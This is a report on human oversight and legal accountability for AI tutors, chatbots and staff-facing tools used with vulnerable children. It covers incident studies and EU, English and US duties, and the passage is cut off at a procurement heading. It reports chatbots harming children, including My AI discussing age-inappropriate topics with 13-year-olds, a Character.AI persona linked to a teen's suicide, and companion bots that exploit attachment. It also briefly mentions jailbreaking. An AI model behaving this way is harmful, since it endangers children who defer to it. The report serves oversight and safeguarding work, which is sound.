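# Human oversight and accountability for AI tools used with vulnerable children

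## The tools, the children and the people responsible

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning particular people to watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately, by assigning people to the work, training them and giving them a place in its structure. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Schools, clinics and children's services use AI both to talk to children and to help adults make decisions about them, and the two uses need different kinds of supervision.

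### Tools that children use and tools that staff use

A child-facing tool is one that a child uses directly, such as a tutor or a chatbot. In 2023 Snap added a chatbot named My AI to its messaging app, Snapchat, which had many under-age users. The chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to the setting rather than to a defect in the model, the trained system that generates the replies.

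Professionals use staff-facing tools, such as risk scores and note-writing systems, in their work about a child. These tools can harm a child who never uses them. In another of the cases that Jiao and colleagues collected, a school's facial recognition system made a false match and flagged a student as a truant, which affected the student's academic record.

A child sees a chatbot's reply as soon as it appears on the screen, but a truancy flag can go to an office first, where staff who check it may catch a mistake before it does harm.

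### Children who cannot raise the alarm

A vulnerable child is one at higher risk of harm because of age, disability, illness, distress, abuse, being in care or similar circumstances. Makers of ordinary consumer products rely a good deal on customers to report faults, but this works badly for AI tools used with vulnerable children.

The child may not notice the error. Jiao and colleagues point out that children tend to defer to apparent authority, so a child is more likely than an adult to follow unsafe advice from something that looks like a tutor or an expert. A child who does notice may not know how to object. Zhao's *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence* describes children as passive subjects of decisions they have little power to understand or contest, and adds that the shortage of accessible ways to get help most affects children in vulnerable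 circumstances. Consent also offers little protection, since the harmed child is often not the person who accepted the terms or chose the settings.

Many children have a parent who makes up for some of this, but a child in care may have no one to do so. If a parent is abusing a child and the tool sends its warnings home, the abuser may read them.

Survey figures suggest that vulnerable children also rely more on chatbots. The *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), from the British online-safety charity Internet Matters, found that 35% of children who had used AI chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among vulnerable children. It also found that 12% of child users said they talked to chatbots because they had no one else to speak with. *Children Turn to AI for Friendship*, by DeKraker, quotes the charity's figure for vulnerable users as 23%. The charity counts children as vulnerable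 if they have an Education, Health and Care Plan (the formal English plan for a child with substantial needs), receive special educational needs support, or have a health condition that requires professional help. It excludes children in care unless they meet one of these criteria, so the figures may not hold for them.

These are children's own accounts of what they do and feel, not measurements of harm. They still matter for oversight because experts cited by Internet Matters suggest that children who use chatbots this way may be less likely to seek help from trusted adults. An institution that waits for complaints will therefore miss some of the cases it most needs to hear about.

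### The organisations behind a tool

The model developer trains the underlying AI model. The product supplier builds a product on a model and sells it to an institution or a family; one company may do both jobs. The deployer is the institution that puts the tool to use, such as a school, a clinic or a local authority. (The EU's AI Act has its own legal definitions of "provider" and "deployer".)

In this invented example, a secondary school in England has 1,000 pupils, 200 of whom have special educational needs and disabilities (SEND, the term used in England for pupils who need extra or different provision). The school adopts a supplier's AI tutor, built on another company's model, for homework and revision.

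Each of the three organisations knows things that the others do not. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model but has probably never heard of the school. The supplier wrote the tutor's instructions, designed what appears on the screen and set the rules for alerts, which warn a person that a child may be at risk or that harmful content has appeared. Only the school knows that a particular 12-year-old went into care last week. The vulnerable group also includes children outside the 200 pupils with SEND, because a bereaved or neglected child may have no SEND.

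### Where failures arise

Jiao and colleagues have made the largest attempt so far to identify where harm to children comes from. Their study covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents, 1,143 of them from the OECD's AI incident monitor. The rest came from two public catalogues of AI failures, AIAAIC (141) and the AI Incident Database (47). They included an incident if AI played a material part, at least one person affected was under 18, and the report gave enough detail to classify both the harm and the failure. After a pilot round, two team members coded the incidents independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They assigned each incident one primary failure, the one most directly involved in the harm.

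| Family of failure | Incidents | Most common failures within it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and organisation | 779 (59%) | Breaking the norms of the setting (398); breaking rules or regulations (227); design that invites over-reliance or seems misleadingly human (146) | Product suppliers, deployers and those who write the rules |
| Misuse | 297 (22%) | Malicious use (228) | Platforms, through the controls they place on users |
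| Model or technical | 196 (15%) | Unreliable performance (128); fabricated content (47) | Model developers |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 (4%) | Leaks of private information | Developers and deployers jointly |

On these figures, a school that relied entirely on the developer's testing of the model would have a defence against about one in seven reported incidents. However, the last column rests on argument rather than a count, because the team did not record which developer or deployer each incident involved. Their term "deployer" also includes companies that build products on someone else's model, called product suppliers above.

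The percentages do not measure a child's risk from any given tool. Press reports and lawsuits cover sudden, shocking events more often than dependency that builds up in private, the sources are mostly in English, and one product can account for many entries. A third of the incidents (447) involve the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children, often through fabricated images of children who had never used the software. An AI tutor used in a school poses a different mix of risks.

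The coding is shaky too. The team measured how well the coders agreed, before discussion, on a random sample of 150 incidents. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The coders reached 0.73 on the category of harm and 0.67 on the type of failure. By convention, a value above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports tentative ones, so the failure counts only just support tentative conclusions. The totals for each family of failures may be somewhat more reliable than the counts within it, because the coders had most trouble telling apart failures in the same family, such as breaking a setting's norms and breaking its rules.

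The study classes inadequate oversight as a deployment failure, but the three most common deployment failures account for all but eight of the incidents in that category. Oversight may have failed more often than this suggests, because the totals omit contributing failures. For example, when an AI weapons detector at an American school mistook a bag of chips for a gun, the coders recorded an unreliable system as the primary failure and the missing human check as a contributing one. The study therefore cannot show how often a competent person in the right place would have prevented the harm.

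### Task, accountability and liability

When people ask who was "responsible" for an incident, they may mean responsibility for a task, accountability or liability. A person is responsible for a task if it is their job to do it. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for what happened, and to face consequences. Liability is legal responsibility to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. In the invented school, a head of year might have the task of reading the tutor's alerts each morning. If the head of year misses one, the school still has to answer to the family for how it arranged the work. Whether the school, the supplier or the developer owes compensation is a separate legal question.

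Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, defend this separation with a hypothetical lender. Its AI system proposes steps such as freezing an account, and a human reviews some 300 proposals a day. Over eight hours, that leaves little more than a minute and a half for each. They argue that the reviewer is one of the lender's controls, so approval does not shift accountability from the lender to the reviewer, and careless approvals are evidence that the lender designed the control badly. This is not settled law, and they acknowledge that no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that delegates work to an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's output.

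They also break an automated process into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and ask who is responsible for each. This makes it much harder to put all the blame on the last person who clicked. With a truancy flag, the model's owner and the school would be responsible for the accuracy of the face match. Whoever set the system's objective would be responsible for the grounds on which it recommends marking the child absent. The member of staff who accepts the recommendation and whoever delegated that authority are responsible for the decision, and the school is responsible for the change to the child's record.

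### Forms of oversight

With a human in the loop, a person approves each output before anyone acts on it. This suits tools that staff use to help make decisions about individual children. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance on automated decision-making from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO asks for human involvement before a decision takes effect and does not accept occasional spot checks as a substitute. It adds that a decision with little impact on most people can have a significant effect on those at risk, such as children.

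A person can approve a tool's output without properly reviewing it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager using recruitment software who studied the candidates marked green but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as fully automated, although a human made the final click. In children's services, the equivalent could be a child with a low risk score whose file nobody opens.

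Teachers cannot feasibly approve every reply from a conversational tutor. If each pupil in the invented school receives 20 replies a day and a teacher needs ten seconds to check each one, checking would take about 56 hours a day for all 1,000 pupils, or about 11 hours for just the 200 with SEND. The school could require approval only for less frequent and more important outputs, such as a progress report that the tutor drafts about a pupil.

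In live supervision, also called having a human on the loop, someone monitors the system as it runs and can interrupt it. In practice, software would flag worrying conversations to a reviewer, who could suspend the tutor or go and find the pupil. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive watching. But a reviewer who depends on alerts will miss any worrying conversation the software doesn't flag.

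The broadest form of oversight is control over whether and how an institution uses a system. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* calls this human-in-command. It includes choosing which pupils may use a tutor, switching off particular features and withdrawing the product. It also lets people see patterns that no single output would reveal. Jiao and colleagues cite a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a persona on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. Every message in such a relationship can stay within a safety threshold, so a person who checked the messages one at a time could have passed them all. Someone with control over the product could have restricted intimate role-play for minors or built in a route to crisis help. The drawback is that people who review patterns and totals tend to discover harm to an individual late.

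Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining the three: broad control over deployment, live supervision of daily running, and individual approval where the stakes are high or the people affected are vulnerable. The arithmetic above shows that a school with a chatbot would have to depart a long way from individual approval, and so would depend heavily on live supervision.

### What a reviewer needs

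A reviewer is a person assigned to check a tool's outputs or alerts and able to act on them. Their oversight is meaningful only if they have the information, competence, time and authority to notice an error and change what happens.

Anyone overseeing an AI tool needs information while there is still time to act, with enough context to recognise the problem. A single alarming sentence may be impossible to judge without the conversation around it. Oversight also requires knowledge of both the tool and the child. Someone who understands chatbots may not recognise signs of abuse, and an experienced teacher may not know how the AI tutor tends to fail. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool from the European Union's data protection supervisor, is unusually concrete about the time and authority reviewers need. It proposes a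 maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, and a formal power to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal.

All four were missing in Poland's job centres. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could in principle override it, but according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. The way the system presented its results made them hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

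Even experts can lack the authority to change how a tool is used. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Sterz and colleagues, whose work the EDPS draws on, add a further condition, "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer actually tries to reduce the risk. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, supports their view. Staff could in theory stop wrong notices, but management rewarded volume over accuracy. One could equally describe this as a failure of time and authority, since a power is of little use if employees miss their performance targets by using it, but the remedy lies with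 management in both cases.

A reviewer who lacks these conditions does little to protect the child and can end up taking the blame for everyone else. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it as a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the press blamed human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the control room had no direct reading of the cooling water level in a critical tank, and managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe.

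Under this concept, the human may still be partly at fault. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was reportedly watching television on a phone. But the software had also misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove. The local police chief said early on that Uber would probably not be at fault. In other cases, the manufacturer is held responsible. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators traced the fault to its software, and the manufacturer faced the lawsuits. Elish suggests that two things helped keep blame off the technicians: the facts emerged slowly, over months of inquiry, and the technicians could not see the malfunction. She is writing about public perception of blame, not legal liability, though she expects perception to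 influence liability.

In the invented school, the head of year who receives the morning alerts is the candidate for this role. Suppose the supplier's alert shows only a pupil's initials and one line of text, the school has set aside no time for reading it, and only the supplier can suspend the tutor. If a pupil comes to harm, the log will show that the head of year opened the alert and did nothing, but not that the supplier chose what the alert displayed or that the school left no time to read it.

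## Dividing legal duties between developers, suppliers and deployers

The hypothetical school can avoid leaving all the blame with its head of year by settling who owes which legal duty before pupils use the tool. Those duties depend on the country, what each organisation does and, more than most buyers expect, which of the tool's features the school uses.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. It binds a supplier that sells an AI tutor in the EU, but not a school in England that uses the same tutor only there.

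### Providers and deployers in the EU

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the current definitions of provider and deployer. A provider is any person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is any person or body using an AI system "under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional.

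Suppose an Irish school bought the same tutor as the English school in the invented example. The supplier would be the provider of the tutor, the developer would be the provider of the underlying model, and the school would be the deployer. Two companies can therefore both be "providers" and have quite different legal duties.

A parent who buys a chatbot for a child to use at home is not a deployer, because the use is personal. The provider still has its duties, but nobody has the duties a school would have as the deployer.

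Supply chains can also include companies that don't fit neatly into any of these roles. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes between foundation model providers, fine-tuners (who train an existing model further), integrators and deployers. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, warns in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest. A school can resolve some of this uncertainty by asking each company to state in writing which role it accepts.

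### Which education tools are high-risk

The Act's rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III, its list of sensitive uses, has four entries for education, which Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, reproduces:

- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process"
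- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

The deciding factor is the tool's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and sales materials. If a provider advertises in a brochure that its tool will tell teachers what grade each pupil deserves, the brochure is evidence of the tool's purpose, regardless of the small print.

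A homework chatbot will often fall outside the high-risk list. Among its examples in *Education and vocational training*, the European Commission classes a personalised learning assistant as high-risk if it writes end-of-unit reports with grades and the teacher uses them to decide final marks. A language app that students choose to use, and that leads to no qualification, is not high-risk. A learning companion for pupils with autism, dyslexia or ADHD is not high-risk either, even though it adjusts the pace and format of their work, offers exercises to reduce stress and informs the teacher's instruction. The Commission excludes it because it is not intended to determine grades or assess learning.

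The education entries cover decisions that can shape someone's education and career, and have little to do with a child's vulnerability. Under these entries, a system that classifies pupils with special educational needs and recommends a placement is high-risk, but a chatbot that an anxious 12-year-old talks to every evening is not, even though it could seriously harm the child by mishandling a disclosure of abuse.

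The Commission's distinction may not hold in every case. An adaptive tutor marks a pupil's practice answers and uses them to choose the next exercise, which looks much like evaluating outcomes to steer learning. In the Commission's examples, it matters whether the results reach a teacher who gives grades, but Annex III contains no such condition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are expressly non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A supplier of an adaptive tutor therefore takes some legal risk if it relies on the examples alone.

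Human involvement, such as a teacher checking the output, does not affect whether a tool is classified as high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The rules for high-risk systems do, however, require human involvement. A separate exemption covers tools that do only narrow or preparatory work, such as calculating a weighted average of marks that teachers have already given, but not systems that profile people. A provider relying on the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the product, so a school can reasonably ask to see that document.

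### Design duties and staffing duties

For high-risk systems, the Act requires the provider to design a system that people can oversee and the deployer to supply people who can oversee it.

The design duty is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of that provision. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

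- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

If the tutor were high-risk, the alerts described earlier, which show a pupil's initials and one line of text, would be hard to reconcile with this list. So would a design that let only the supplier suspend the tutor.

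Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule would cover a school camera that recognises pupils as they walk past. If the rule had applied to the facial recognition system that wrongly flagged a student as a truant, two people would have had to confirm the match before anyone changed the attendance record.

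The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act therefore covers three of the four conditions for meaningful oversight, with information in Article 14 and competence and authority in Article 26. It does not mention the fourth, time. "Support" arguably includes enough hours to do the work, and a school would be wise to assume so, but the Act sets no explicit workload limit that an overloaded reviewer could cite.

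Article 26 also requires a deployer to:

- use the system according to its instructions
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities if it may present a risk
- keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them
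- inform staff before using the system in their workplace

A public authority must also check that the system is registered in the EU's database and may not use it if it is not. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people about the system's use, but it does not mention parents or explain how to inform a seven-year-old, so the school has to work that out for itself.

Providers and deployers share responsibility for the competence of the people overseeing a system. According to Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the provider's measures should help guarantee, where appropriate, that these people are competent. A provider that writes "a trained person should review this" without saying what the training must cover has done only part of its job.

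### Can a deployer ignore the provider's oversight measures?

If a provider specifies that a member of staff must review every warning within an hour, and the school decides not to do this, it is not obvious whether the school has broken the law.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) discusses the Act's oversight provisions as obligations on system providers and model providers. On a stronger version of this view, deployers need not implement the oversight measures at all. The Act's text gives this some support. Article 14 covers system design and requires the provider to identify measures "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", which is not quite an order to the deployer. Article 26 never states outright that deployers must implement the measures, and its third paragraph protects the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities".

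But the rest of that sentence contradicts the argument, because the freedom exists for the purpose of implementing the measures the provider has indicated. It lets a school choose the member of staff, the rota and the room, and it makes little sense unless the school is going to implement the measures in some form.

The first paragraph of Article 26 also requires deployers to take appropriate steps to use the system according to its instructions. Under Article 13, those instructions must describe the human oversight measures, so a school that drops the one-hour review is no longer following the instructions. The duty to assign competent people applies whatever the provider has written.

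Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, reaches the same result with a different argument. Constantino reads Articles 14 and 26 together as binding both developers and deployers, because requiring controls would be pointless if nobody operated them. Some scholars and practitioners may hold that Article 14 binds only developers, and Constantino concedes that it remains to be seen how the two provisions will apply in practice. The argument is reasonable, but it isn't really needed, because Article 26 binds the school even if Article 14 is a design rule for providers alone.

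A real weakness is that the deployer's duty depends heavily on how well the provider writes its instructions. If the provider asks for a review within an hour by someone trained in safeguarding, the school has something definite to comply with. If the provider writes only "human supervision is recommended", the school must still assign a competent person, but hardly anything governs what that person does. If the tool is not high-risk, neither article applies.

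### When a school becomes a provider

A deployer can acquire the provider's duties without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- making a substantial modification to a high-risk system
- changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The third is the one a school is most likely to trigger by mistake. Suppose the Irish school's supplier sells the tutor for homework and revision only, but a department starts using the tutor's progress summaries to help set final grades. On a plain reading of the Act, the school has given the tutor a new purpose that is on the high-risk list. It would then have all of a provider's duties, which few schools could meet. These include technical documentation and a conformity assessment, the formal process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements.

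Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must normally hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms such as "not for grading" therefore protects the supplier in two ways. It keeps the tutor off the high-risk list, and a school that ignores it takes on a provider's duties with no right to the supplier's help. Somebody at the school needs to read that line and tell the heads of department.

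Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the supplier of any AI model or other component built into it. The agreement must cover the information, access and assistance the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Breaches can now lead to fines.

The school is not a party to this agreement and learns about the model mostly through the supplier. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, widen the gaps in knowledge between model provider, system provider and deployer. A tutor that could message parents or book support sessions by itself would raise this problem for a school.

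### What applies now and what comes later

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The duties in Articles 14, 25 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include the four in education. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

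If the provider put the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to that type of system only once its design changes significantly. A private school could therefore buy a marking system in 2029 that had been on sale since 2027, and neither the school nor the provider would owe the oversight duties as long as the design stayed the same. But suppliers often change AI products, and replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this should cover tools made for state schools.

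Article 5 of the Act already applies, whether or not a tool is high-risk. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned selling or using systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, even if nobody intended this. A companion chatbot that played on a lonely child's attachment to keep the child talking late into the night might be banned, if the harm were serious enough. An AI tutor that gave bad advice once, or failed to pass on a disclosure, probably would not be.

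Two further bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both address a kind of harm that was common among the incidents Jiao and colleagues collected. The European Union divides the duty according to what each side controls. A provider breaks the law if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using the system for that purpose. If a school's image tool produced something unlawful by accident, the school would not breach these bans, but the company that sold the tool without reasonable safeguards could.

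Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the people they will use it on. Since the Omnibus softened this duty in July 2026, they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. For an Irish school that uses an AI homework tutor, the Act now requires little else to prepare staff.

### England: the supplier answers for its supply chain

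England has no equivalent of the AI Act, so schools there have to piece the duties together from education guidance and from safeguarding, data protection and online safety law.

The Department for Education's guidance *Generative AI* (2026) sets product safety standards, mainly for companies that sell to schools. It usually uses "developers" to mean educational technology companies, not the companies that train the underlying models. It recognises that some standards have to be met further up the supply chain, and makes the supplier dealing directly with the school responsible for assuring that they are met.

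The standards call for robust protection against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into producing prohibited material. Much of that protection comes from the model's training, in which the invented school's supplier had no part. Under the supply-chain rule, the supplier still has to satisfy itself that the protection works in the tutor, by testing the tutor or getting evidence from the developer. It can't simply refer the school to the developer. The standards also call for testing before a new version or model is released, so if the developer replaces its model mid-term, the supplier should test the tutor again before pupils use the new model.

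This is simpler for a school than the EU's system of roles because it gives the school one company to ask. Its weakness is that the standards are guidance and do not create a statutory duty of their own. The Department expects compliance and suggests that meeting the standards could help companies and schools obey existing laws. According to the law firm Stone King's *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, the latest revision did not substantively change the legislation and regulation that products must comply with. A school that wants to be able to enforce the standards needs to put them in its contract.

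### The school keeps its safeguarding duty

A school that buys a well-tested AI tutor still has its own duty to keep pupils safe. Under section 175 of the Education Act 2002, the governing body of a maintained school must arrange for the school to carry out its functions with a view to safeguarding and promoting pupils' welfare. Academies and independent schools have a similar duty under separate regulations. All of them must have regard to *Keeping children safe in education*, the government's statutory guidance.

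That guidance gives lead responsibility for child protection to the designated safeguarding lead, a senior member of staff. Trained deputies can do some of the work, but the safeguarding lead keeps the lead responsibility. A supplier can send an alert, and the Department for Education expects suppliers to confirm the safeguarding lead's contact details before activating the product. The supplier cannot decide for the school whether a pupil's message calls for a conversation, a phone call home or a referral to social services.

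The public sector equality duty also stays with the school, which must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination when it makes decisions, including its choice of AI tutor. If the invented school's tutor worked badly with screen readers, or misread the way some autistic pupils write, the supplier's good average results would not show that the school had considered those pupils.

### Controllers and processors of children's data

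Data protection law divides duties differently, between controllers and processors. Under the UK GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. The UK has kept these concepts from EU law, so the division is much the same in an Irish school.

In the invented school's basic arrangement, the school is the controller of pupils' conversations with the tutor and the supplier is its processor. If the supplier sends those conversations to the developer's model, the developer is usually a further processor, or sub-processor. The supplier needs the school's authorisation to involve the developer, must bind it to equivalent data protection terms, and remains liable to the school if the developer fails to meet them. These duties are law, unlike the Department's similar supply-chain rule.

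A supplier that decides to train its next product on pupils' conversations becomes a controller for that use of the data, because it is pursuing a purpose of its own. A contract that calls the supplier a processor does not change this, since legal roles depend on who actually makes the decisions. The Department for Education expects products not to use personal data for commercial purposes, including further training, without confirming a lawful basis.

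These labels determine who is responsible for data, but little else. A supplier can fulfil its duties as a processor, keeping every conversation secure and deleting it on time, while its AI tutor gives a pupil dangerous advice. Data protection paperwork is not designed to show whether the tutor's replies are safe, though schools sometimes treat it as the main safety check on a new product. The accompanying impact assessment is part of the buying process.

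### The gap in the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services within its scope to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and content harmful to children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. According to the Department for Education, it covers generative AI services that let users share content with each other or that search live websites to provide results.

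The UK's Online Safety Act does not cover a standalone chatbot that generates its own replies, does not search the live internet and does not let users share what it produces. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that two chatbots posing a similar risk can therefore come with different protections. In 2026, for example, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

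The invented school's tutor falls into this gap as long as it answers only from its model and the school's course materials. If the supplier adds live web search or lets pupils share conversations with each other, the tutor may come under the Act. The supplier can make either change in a product update, without anyone at the school signing anything.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to close the gap. Their consultation on how to use it runs from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027, and they plan to lay regulations in Parliament later in 2027. Once a service is fully in scope, its provider will have to assess the risk that it produces illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom will be able to fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

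The proposals, as announced, concern illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide. The existing Act also protects children from lawful but harmful material, including bullying and the promotion of eating disorders. A standalone AI tutor that coached a pupil in extreme dieting could therefore remain outside the Act even after the new regulations. For that kind of harm, the school would still depend on its own staff, its contract and the Department's standards.

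### The United States: privacy law and companion chatbots

American federal law divides duties mainly through two privacy laws, one aimed at schools and the other at companies.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools that receive federal education funding. These schools generally need a parent's written consent before they disclose identifiable information from a pupil's education records. Most schools share records with software companies under the "school official" exception, which treats the vendor much like a member of staff. The vendor must perform a service that the school would otherwise use its own employees for, remain under the school's direct control in how it uses and maintains the records, and use them only for the purpose the school authorised. The school must therefore be able to show that it controls what the vendor does with the records,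 which is hard under a standard click-through agreement that lets the vendor change its data practices at will.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) binds operators of commercial online services if the service is directed at children under 13 or the operator knows it is collecting personal information from them. Operators need verifiable parental consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has long advised that a school may consent in the parents' place if the operator uses the data only for an educational purpose. The FTC proposed writing this into its COPPA rule but left it out of the amendments it adopted in 2025, so schools and vendors still rely on guidance.

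Operators had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the amended rule. It requires them to have a written security programme and a written retention policy, and bars them from keeping children's data indefinitely. Before passing the data to another company, an operator must take reasonable steps to check that the recipient can protect it, and get written assurances. The operator also needs separate parental consent for disclosures that are not integral to the service, which the FTC has said include disclosures of children's data to train AI. An American supplier of the invented tutor would therefore have to know what the model developer does with the conversations of pupils under 13.

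Neither law deals with what a chatbot tells a child. Some states have begun to address this with laws on companion chatbots, which put duties on the "operator", usually the company that offers the chatbot to the public.

California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI, by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit material. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services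 and remind them regularly that they are not talking to a human.

A homework tutor may not count as a companion, particularly if its designers have avoided giving it a personality. But pupils also use tutors for company, and a tutor that remembers them and chats warmly from week to week starts to resemble a companion as California describes it.

These state laws rely on automatic safeguards. An operator can satisfy the crisis provisions by showing a child a helpline number. Neither law requires a human to read the conversation or anyone to tell the child's school. An American school that wants a person to step in has to arrange this itself and get the vendor to agree.

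### Who owes what in the invented school

The table applies the English rules to the invented school, assuming its tutor is a standalone, one-to-one chatbot. Some of the help in the third column is legally required, such as a processor's assistance to a controller. The school or the supplier will have to secure the rest by contract, including most of what the developer contributes.

Every duty in the table falls on an organisation or its governing body, not on individual staff such as the head of year who reads the morning alerts.

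| Duty | Who holds it | Who must help | Evidence that it was done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assure that the tutor meets the Department's safety standards, including those that depend on the model | Supplier | Developer, with test results and notice of model changes | Dated tests of the tutor on its current model, including tests with pupils with SEND |
| State what the tutor is for, and report new features that change this | Supplier | School, by describing how staff actually use it | Purpose statement and a dated list of changes |
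| Safeguard the pupils who use the tutor | Governing body, with the designated safeguarding lead in charge of daily practice | Supplier, with alerts that reach the right person and make sense | Named staff with protected time, a policy that covers the tutor, and records of action on concerns |
| Consider the effect on disabled pupils and others whom equality law protects | School | Supplier, with accessibility information and results for different groups | Record of the decision, made before adoption |
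| Decide why and how the tutor uses pupils' data, and explain this to them | School, as controller | Supplier, as processor | Impact assessment, and a privacy notice that pupils can understand |
| Handle the data only as the school instructs, and bind the developer to equivalent terms | Supplier, as processor | Developer, as sub-processor | Signed data terms with both companies, and confirmation that neither trains on pupils' conversations |
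| Assess the risk of illegal and harmful content under the Online Safety Act | Nobody at present; the supplier, if it adds live search or sharing between users | School, by asking about each new feature | Supplier's written statement on whether the Act applies, and its risk assessment if it does |

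## Assessing and buying a tool

The supplier has to provide much of the evidence in that table, and the school has the best chance of getting it before signing a contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. The steps below are in the order a school, clinic or council would normally take them. A trial exposes children and their data to the tool, so it should come after the impact assessment.

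### State the purpose and the children concerned

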